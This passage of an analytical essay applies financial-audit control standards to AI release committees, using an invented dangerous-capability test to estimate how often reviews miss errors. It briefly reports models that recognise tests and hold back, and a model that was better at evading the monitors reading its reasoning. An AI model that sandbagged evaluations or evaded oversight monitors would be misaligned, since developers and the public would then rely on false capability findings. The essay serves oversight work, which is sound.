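| Correlation to assertions | Accepts the summary as proof of sound scoring, a complete list of runs and good elicitation | Checks each of these directly |
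| Expectation | None in writing | A range written before testing, which decides what the committee reads first |
| Investigation threshold | 4 or more successes in 20 | 2 or more successes in 20 |
| Disaggregation | One pooled success rate | Every attempt, by test set-up |
| Consistency | Checks depend on how close the launch is | The same minimum checks for every release |

Of these, only the investigation threshold has a chance that can be calculated from the binomial distribution. A model at the limit reaches version A's threshold 59 percent of the time and version B's 93 percent. The other chances have to be assumed. Suppose that committee A, which tends to accept the testing team's explanations, resolves 70 percent of its investigations correctly, and that managers act on 80 percent of the correct findings. For committee B, suppose the figures are 90 and 95 percent. Committee A then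 catches 0.59 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 33 percent, of models at the limit, and committee B catches 0.93 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 80 percent.

The assumed figures for investigators and managers matter about as much as the threshold. If committee A kept its threshold but had B's investigators and managers, it would catch 50 percent. If it kept its people but adopted B's threshold, it would catch 52 percent. Even perfect investigators and managers would bring it only to 59 percent.

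Version B's advantage could also shrink in practice, because its lower threshold triggers more investigations and a tired committee may do them badly. But B would do worse than A only if fewer than about 35 percent of its investigations led to the right decision.

The calculation leaves out the written forecast that made the reported 1 in 20 look suspicious, because a committee can't count on having a good forecast.

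Cushing's formula also accounts for false alarms. Suppose that 90 of 100 draft findings of "below" are right (true rate 5 percent) and 10 are wrong (true rate 20 percent), and that each committee recognises 95 percent of its false alarms. After the review, about 93 of A's findings are right and about 97 of B's. These totals are close because most of the drafts were right to begin with. But A misses about 7 of the 10 dangerous errors and B misses about 2, though B also wrongly moves about one harmless model to "above".

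### When the test understates the model

Both calculations assume that the 20 attempts measured the model's full ability. If weak elicitation halves the success rate, a model that could succeed in 20 percent of attempts succeeds in only 10 percent during the test. Committee A then investigates 13 percent of the time instead of 59, and committee B 61 percent instead of 93. With the other assumptions unchanged, A catches about 7 percent of these models and B about 52 percent.

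B's members have not changed, and even if they never made a mistake, they would catch only 61 percent, because a review cannot be more precise than its evidence.

The 52 percent is probably too high, because it assumes that B's investigators notice the weak tools nine times in ten. They might instead go straight to the second stage of 100 new attempts and use the same tools. A model with a measured rate of 10 percent would score 12 or fewer about 80 percent of the time, in which case the committee would clear it. B's overall catch rate would then be about 11 percent.

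Halving is also an assumption, but differences in elicitation can be large. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about one testing configuration. It cites METR's 2024 finding that, on certain agentic tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. A new model tested with weak elicitation could therefore easily look worse to a committee than its predecessor.

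*A Stochastic Model of the Internal Control System* (Yu and Neter, 1973) shows the same problem in a hypothetical payroll. An attendant records someone's hours wrongly. A clerk then correctly multiplies the wrong hours by the pay rate, so the pay and tax deductions are wrong too. Of the documents that reach the final reviewer, the controller, 10.6 percent contain some error. He approves 99 percent of the correct documents and 65 to 92 percent of the flawed ones, depending on the kind of error. About 8.7 percent of the documents he approves are still wrong. A colleague who goes back to the original time card can correct the hours, the pay and the deductions together.

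If a test's token limit is too low, the success count, percentage and upper bound can all be calculated correctly from its results, so a release committee that checks only the arithmetic will miss the error. The committee has to check the test set-up, just as a payroll reviewer has to check hours against time cards.

### What other controls can add

A company rarely relies on one review. The PCAOB staff accept that a review too imprecise to be effective on its own may be effective when combined with other controls. A release committee could combine its review with checks on the evaluation data, independent re-testing and monitoring after release.

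Data checks let the team correct the evidence before the committee sees it. Suppose faulty scoring, rather than weak elicitation, halves the measured rate, and a check of the scoring software finds the fault 80 percent of the time. If the team then corrects the scores, committee A's catch rate rises from 7 to 28 percent and B's from 52 to 74 percent. Even a perfect check would restore A's rate only to 33 percent, because A's threshold and investigators would still let most errors through.

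The check would do nothing about weak elicitation. Vasarhelyi writes that the more finely a control focuses on one type of error, the more likely it is to be ineffective against others. He suggests a grid of controls against types of error, with each cell giving the chance that the control detects the error. A developer could fill in such a grid for the claims behind a determination. If no control has a good chance of detecting a particular error, such as a model that recognises the test and holds back, the developer has found a gap that further checks of the scoring will not fill.

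The value of a second opinion depends on what the second group looks at. In the table, weak elicitation has again halved the measured rate in the first test. The second group uses the same threshold as the first and is assumed to have the same chances of resolving an alarm and getting managers to act. Either group can reverse the finding.

| What the developer adds | Version A catches | Version B catches |
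|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 52% |
| A second panel that reads the same 20 results | 11% | 60% |
| A second team that runs 20 new attempts with the same weak tools | 14% | 77% |
| A second team that runs 20 new attempts with tools that draw out the full 20 percent | 38% | 90% |

A second panel adds little because it reviews the same 20 attempts as the first. If those attempts contain no more than one success, none of B's panels will investigate, so B can't catch more than 61 percent however many panels the developer appoints. Running new attempts would help somewhat because results vary by chance, but only better tools address the cause of the misses.

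Simply multiplying the two groups' chances of missing an error ignores any dependence between them. George Bodnar raised this objection to Cushing's model in 1975, and Vasarhelyi thought that Bodnar had not satisfactorily resolved it. Yu and Neter's mathematics also required independent steps, but they did not consider this a serious restriction because companies typically separate people's duties. Separating duties is less reassuring for a release, where both groups may depend on the same test.

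The re-testers also need some independence from the people they are checking. PCAOB staff say that people who test a control are less objective if they report to those responsible for operating it. Auditors shouldn't use the work of anyone with low objectivity, however competent. If the invented re-testing team reported to the head of testing, an auditor would discount its results.

Monitoring after release could catch a false "below" that every earlier control missed, including one caused by a model that held back in tests. But it works only after customers have the model. It could compensate for a weak review if the developer could spot misuse quickly and withdraw the dangerous ability before anyone did serious damage. It could not if the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because users could run their own copies without the developer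 seeing how they used them.

A developer that wants credit for any of these controls has to test them. PCAOB inspectors found an audit team that had excused a company's weak controls on the grounds that other controls compensated for them. The team judged one of the compensating controls effective even though it had missed an error larger than the team's materiality threshold.

### How bad is the shortfall?

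PCAOB's standard AS 2201 defines three grades of control failure. A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control doesn't allow staff, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements promptly. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement won't be prevented or detected promptly. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting. If there is even one material weakness, the auditor can't call the company's internal control effective.

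An auditor would grade the controls by how likely they are to fail and how large the resulting error could be, whether or not an error has happened. So a release committee that has never missed an error could still have a material weakness, and one that has missed an error might have a lesser fault.

The standard also notes that a company can usually overstate an account by no more than the amount it recorded, but can understate it by more. The same reasoning applies well to sign-offs. If the invented team reports 1 success in 20, the true count can be at most 1 lower but up to 19 higher, and undercounting is the dangerous error.

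Applying these grades to the two committees is only an analogy. Likelihood depends partly on how often a model at the limit comes up for review. Suppose the developer releases eight models a year and each has a 10 percent chance of being at the limit. With sound tests, version A would let at least one false "below" through in about 43 percent of years, and version B in about 15 percent. With weak elicitation, these figures rise to 54 and 33 percent.

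Version A has a material weakness on any reasonable reading. A failure is likely, and any failure would mean releasing a model without safeguards that the developer's policy requires. The weakness is in the design, since the committee would miss 41 percent of models at the limit even if everyone did their job perfectly.

Version B is a closer call. AS 2201 tells auditors to consider what assurance would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs, and such officials probably wouldn't accept a 15 percent chance each year of releasing a dangerous model unprotected. If nobody has checked the elicitation, the auditor has to allow for the 33 percent chance as well, and B also has a material weakness. If the developer adds the second team with strong tools, and an auditor has tested that team's work, the chance falls to about 3 percent a year with a sound first test and 8 percent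 with a weak one. A significant deficiency would then be a fair grade.

These grades are only as reliable as the assumed chances behind them. PCAOB inspectors criticised an audit team that accepted a company's own calculation of how large an error its weak controls could allow, without asking whether the assumptions were reasonable. If a developer graded its own committee using 90 and 95 percent, an auditor should ask the same about those figures. AS 2201 doesn't require a percentage for the likelihood, so an auditor could reach the grade for version A just by noticing that its investigation threshold equals the limit.

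An auditor also needs to grade small faults together. Suppose the scoring software missed two successes and the team left two other successful runs out of the report. Correcting only the first fault would give a result of 3 in 20, and correcting only the second would give 3 in 22, both below the limit. Correcting both gives 5 in 22, or about 23 percent, which is over the limit, so the determination is wrong. An auditor who graded each fault separately would call neither material.

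Lapses in carrying out a well-designed control also count. *A Framework for Evaluating Process/Transaction-Level Exceptions and Deficiencies* (2004), which nine accounting firms wrote for the standard that preceded AS 2201, presumed that a single lapse in a control performed less often than daily was a deficiency, unless further testing showed that the lapse was unrepresentative. This reasoning suits a committee that meets eight times a year, because there are few other reviews to weigh against the one it skipped. The firms also warned that different people could grade the same facts differently.

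### What would the auditor ask?

AS 2201 recommends a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's financial records, using the same documents and systems as the staff. At each important point she asks them what the procedure requires. In the invented case, she could pick one of the 19 failed attempts and follow it from when the team started it, through the transcript and the scoring software, to the summary and the committee's minutes. She would also ask what happens when an attempt crashes or the score looks wrong. If nobody can tell her what happens to a crashed attempt, she has found a missing control.

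She would then question the reviewer about the sign-off as a whole. The questions below are adapted from those auditors ask about a management review, and the invented developer could keep the records.

| Question to the reviewer | Record that would support the answer |
|---|---|
| Which errors would have reversed this determination, and how did you look for them? | The committee's mandate, and its list of possible errors with the checks it made for each |
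| What result did you expect, and when did you decide that? | A forecast dated before testing began |
| Which results would have made you investigate? | Triggers fixed in advance, and the reasoning that links them to the limit |
| How do you know the report includes every run? | The system's own list of runs, matched to the reported attempts, with reasons for each exclusion |
| How do you know the scores are right? | A replay of the known solution, and transcripts that someone outside the team scored again |
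| Could somebody have got more out of the model? | The tools, prompts and token limits in each set-up, and the results of the independent re-test |
| What was the last figure you questioned, and what did you find? | The investigation file, with the causes considered, the new attempts and any correction |
| Did the finding change anything? | The revised determination, or an order for safeguards or more tests |
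| Who could have overruled you? | The written rules on who decides, and minutes of any disagreement |
| Is the released model the one you reviewed? | The version number in the sign-off, matched to the released version and its training log |

Because inquiry alone is not enough, the auditor would also repeat the committee's analysis of at least one past release from the original records. If the committee had passed a result that she would have investigated, she would ask why and check whether the same reasoning had let other results through. Under AS 2201, she generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than to conclude that it is.

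## Does a test made for financial reporting suit model releases, and does anyone require it?

An auditor who put those ten questions to a release committee would be using a method that accountants developed for financial reporting. Critics could object that no ledger records a model's abilities, that a model may hide what it can do, that some errors do permanent harm, and that few people are qualified to sign. The first two objections each defeat part of the analogy between financial reporting and model releases. The last two do not, but they change how a developer should apply it.

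### Abilities have no ledger

Accountants work under agreed rules, so two of them recording the same sale should reach nearly the same figure. Later payments also provide a check on their work, because no customer will pay for the wholesaler's doubled order and someone will eventually ask why.

Two release committees could each see 1 success in 20 and reach different conclusions under their own developers' policies, and no later payment would show which was right. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models and address narrower systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that financial auditors have materiality thresholds, but that nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new assessment.

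Financial accounts also contain estimates. A bank's reserve for bad loans is a guess about the future, and auditors review it by examining the method, the data and the assumptions. But borrowers eventually repay or default, so the bank learns how good its guess was. A developer may never find out. If customers repeatedly break into networks with the invented model, "below" was probably wrong, but an absence of break-ins wouldn't show that it was right, because perhaps nobody tried.

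So a committee can't check its determination against the truth the way the finance manager can check sales against payments. It can still check some claims against records such as the list of runs, the transcripts and the version number, and it can find a missing run there as easily as the manager can find a missing sale. But no record shows whether the test measured the right ability or whether the team drew it out fully, so the committee needs new tests and argument for those questions.

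### A model that recognises the test

Unlike ovens counted in a warehouse, a model might behave differently when it is tested. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

Auditors are used to people who hide things, so they count stock without warning and ask banks to confirm balances directly. Developers can also gather evidence outside formal tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes monitoring models during training and internal use, alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI accepts that models may act differently when they recognise a test, but reports that the test scores were still somewhat informative.

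That is the company's own account, and it concerns behaviour such as deception, not dangerous abilities. Monitoring helps less with abilities because employees rarely ask a model to do something like attack a hospital. A review alone can't catch a model that holds back in every test, so the committee could only state that limit in its sign-off and record any evidence that the model was trying its best.

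### Errors that nobody can restate

A company that finds a mistake in its accounts can publish corrected ones, though this doesn't repay an investor who sold at the wrong price. A developer can't undo an attack carried out with its model, and the worst harm from a model could be far greater than from misstated accounts.

This objection applies more to auditors' tolerance and timing than to the idea of precision. Auditors aim for reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, and they issue their opinion after the year has ended. If a control is weak, the company can repair it for the following year. A release committee's first mistake may be the one that matters, so the committee needs a lower investigation threshold than a finance manager would, and an outside check before the release instead of an annual one.

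Brundage and colleagues similarly propose reviewing governance periodically, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and fast-changing behaviour continuously. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them stopped being true.

### Few people are both competent and independent

Many of the people who understand the most advanced models hold shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning any direct stake in the company they audit, but would let other team members own one if they disclosed it. They would also let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's lead.

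Financial independence is also a problem. In other fields, a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's yearly fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers, in equal shares, would need 11 clients to keep each below 10 percent. Only about 12 companies have adopted safety policies of the kind Anthropic introduced in 2023, so the firm would need almost all of them as clients.

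The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how limited the supply of outside review is. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

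Auditors deal with a shortage of qualified people by splitting the work. A lead auditor who can't value a complicated asset brings in a specialist and takes responsibility for the result. The invented committee could likewise pair a network expert from inside the company with an outsider who has no stake in the launch. The shortage makes good reviews harder to staff, as it would for any other method that relies on expert judgement.

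### What the alternatives ask of the person who signs

One alternative is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, which Google DeepMind requires at its Critical Capability Levels. Another is independent re-testing by a second team. Brundage and colleagues propose a third, four AI Assurance Levels that express how much confidence an outside audit deserves. The table lists the inferred requirements for a signer under each approach.

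| Method | What the signer must be able to say | What that takes in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Precise review | We would have caught an error large enough to change this finding | The list of runs, the transcripts and triggers fixed in advance |
| Safety case | Every step in the argument that this model is safe enough holds | Reasons why 1 in 20 on a simulated network says something about real ones |
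| Independent re-test | Another team's result agrees with ours, or we know why it doesn't | New attempts by people who choose their own tools |
| Assurance level | This is how confident the auditor is, and these errors remain possible | A statement of the access, time and assumptions behind the audit |

The safety case is the most demanding on paper, because the developer has to show that the model is safe, not just report that no test found a danger. It also covers safeguards, which a capability score leaves out. But a sound argument can rest on a wrong number. If the scoring software missed three successes, a case based on "1 in 20" would be just as persuasive, so someone would still have to review the inputs precisely.

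Re-testing addresses poor elicitation, which a reviewer can't fix by reading. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside teams applying their own methods to early versions of its models, a practice that began with GPT-4. For GPT-5, the subjects included long autonomous tasks, deception, planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. These tests supplement those under OpenAI's own framework, so someone still has to decide what to do when the results disagree. If a second team got 4 in 20 on a different network, the invented committee might dismiss the result because the test was harder or easier. It would do better to agree beforehand to use the higher figure unless someone can show a fault in it.

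The assurance levels differ in time, access and trust:

- At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system, mostly through the same kind of interface that customers use. They rely heavily on what the company tells them and can miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal.
- At level 2, they spend months, repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, read release checklists and decision records, and interview staff. They can catch selective reporting, but not a determined effort to conceal.
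- At level 3, they work with the company for years, with full access to its models and the authority to examine anything.
- At level 4, they monitor continuously and expect to detect deliberate deception.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought neither of the top two levels was feasible yet. They loosely estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The invented developer, with eight releases a year, would pay $2.4 million to $4.8 million a year to have them all audited at level 1. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work if companies adopted the scheme. However, the paper's warnings about auditors who depend on their clients also apply to those organisations.

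The levels grade the auditor's confidence, not the precision of the company's own review. In the paper's example of a level 2 conclusion, the auditors reproduced the company's capability evaluations and confirmed that it had followed its release gate. Version A, the weaker of the two invented committees, would also have followed its gate, but it catches only a third of models at the limit because the gate is badly designed. An auditor at level 2 would see the documents needed to discover this, but would discover it only if she asked how large an error the gate lets through.

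### An internal audit of the committee

Large companies often have an internal audit team that checks their controls and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI developers, whose auditors would work at three levels: the model, the technical systems around it, and governance. Governance audits would check whether the right people make decisions with the right information, and the paper lists "deployment decision governance" as one example of what to audit.

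Their sample tests are practical. An internal auditor would look for:

- a release that went ahead despite a documented, unresolved safety concern or dissent;
- a decision that the safety framework stopped or materially changed;
- a gap between actual deployment decisions and the company's stated numerical limits;
- a mismatch between the version the testers evaluated and the version in production.

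The last two would catch material errors in the invented case. The first could reward a bad committee, because reviewers who never look for errors have no concerns to document. The second is evidence of authority more than precision. OpenAI would probably pass the second, since Zico Kolter testified that its safety committee had twice formally asked for a delay (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

Gomez and colleagues rate governance reviews as the cheapest level and their findings as the longest-lasting, but consider them insufficient alone and favour combining the levels. They cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on paper before its 2017 breach but left known flaws unpatched. At the model level, the auditor would check whether testers used rigorous elicitation and whether the results reflect what the model can do. This is much closer to a test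 of precision than a governance review is.

They consider annual cycles best suited to governance, with extra reviews when something goes wrong. They also estimate that major models are released roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three sign-offs. Three clean reviews would prove even less than the eight in the invented example, so an internal auditor would learn more from planted errors or from sitting in on the next review.

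### What governments and the accord require

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls operate as intended and whether staff fix the problems they find.
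3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that fixes happen.

This is recognisably the structure of financial auditing. But as the National Law Review points out, the accord has no legal force, and it leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, how to test and whether anyone publishes the results. Its phrase "operating as intended" also covers only operating effectiveness, and an auditor would examine design as well. Version A operates as intended, because the developer intended a review that only confirms the process. It could therefore pass the second and third layers without anyone asking about its design.

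The US government may have more detailed expectations. In August, Nolan reported on a White House meeting with the main developers about regulating frontier models (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Because the rulebook is private, outsiders can't check whether it covers the quality of a company's reviews.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to the sign-off. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they use third parties and how they review their risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law lets developers set their own standard of review, so the invented developer could comply by describing version A accurately and following that description.

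Two other California bills mainly concern who does the checking. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Such rules could help with independence, but an enrolled auditor may still have no test for the precision of a committee's review.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Incident reports could reveal that a committee keeps missing errors, but only after those errors have led to incidents.

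The European Union comes closer to the auditors' idea. Its AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Gomez and colleagues explain that Commitment 8 of the code requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking that their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can choose who does the checking and how.

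The code also requires signatories to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation. This is the closest any of these instruments comes to a precision requirement, and it resembles the warning level the invented committee could set below 20 percent. But the code gives no figure for the margin, and a signatory could allow generously for weak tests while its committee overlooked a deleted run.

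### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI links its November agreements with outside assessors to the accord, according to ITPro. An auditor would want to know whether each assessor tests the model or OpenAI's own checks of it. The classification in the table's last column is inferred from the terms that thezvi quotes.

| Assessor | Subject | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training, tests or internal use show a model trying to subvert oversight, and whether its reasoning would reveal this | Mostly the model, partly the monitoring |
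| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | The model |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed | The model, and indirectly the checks |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations after the main training stage | The tests |

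METR's part could produce the most useful evidence about precision. Any failures it finds that OpenAI's monitors missed would give some indication of how much the monitors let through, as planted errors would. The scope of a second METR assessment, of the monitors themselves, has not yet been agreed.

Transluce comes nearest to reviewing a review. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says it will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Because these evaluations test behaviour, a fault in a network-attack test like the invented example would be outside the pilot's scope.

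Assessors have good reasons to work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An assessor who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the committee would have noticed a problem.

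The dispute is over how much the assessors will see. Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can speak to, and that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. thezvi quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, who make much the same criticism and argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance, but they also worked closely on METR's Hugging Face inquiry.

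Apollo has some protection because it can explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI won't confirm something that employees told the team, Apollo can't publish it without independent evidence, but it can disclose the refusal. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have assessors, like financial auditors, draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason.

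OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish, which is one of seven principles covered in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a security flaw, but a published report on a review control should still describe the fault as the assessors found it, because a reader judging the committee needs to know what it had missed.

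thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The closest thing to such a check is a follow-on that OpenAI and Transluce plan to run for about eight weeks in early 2027, which would give Transluce information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. An auditor would use that information to repeat the committee's analysis of a past release.
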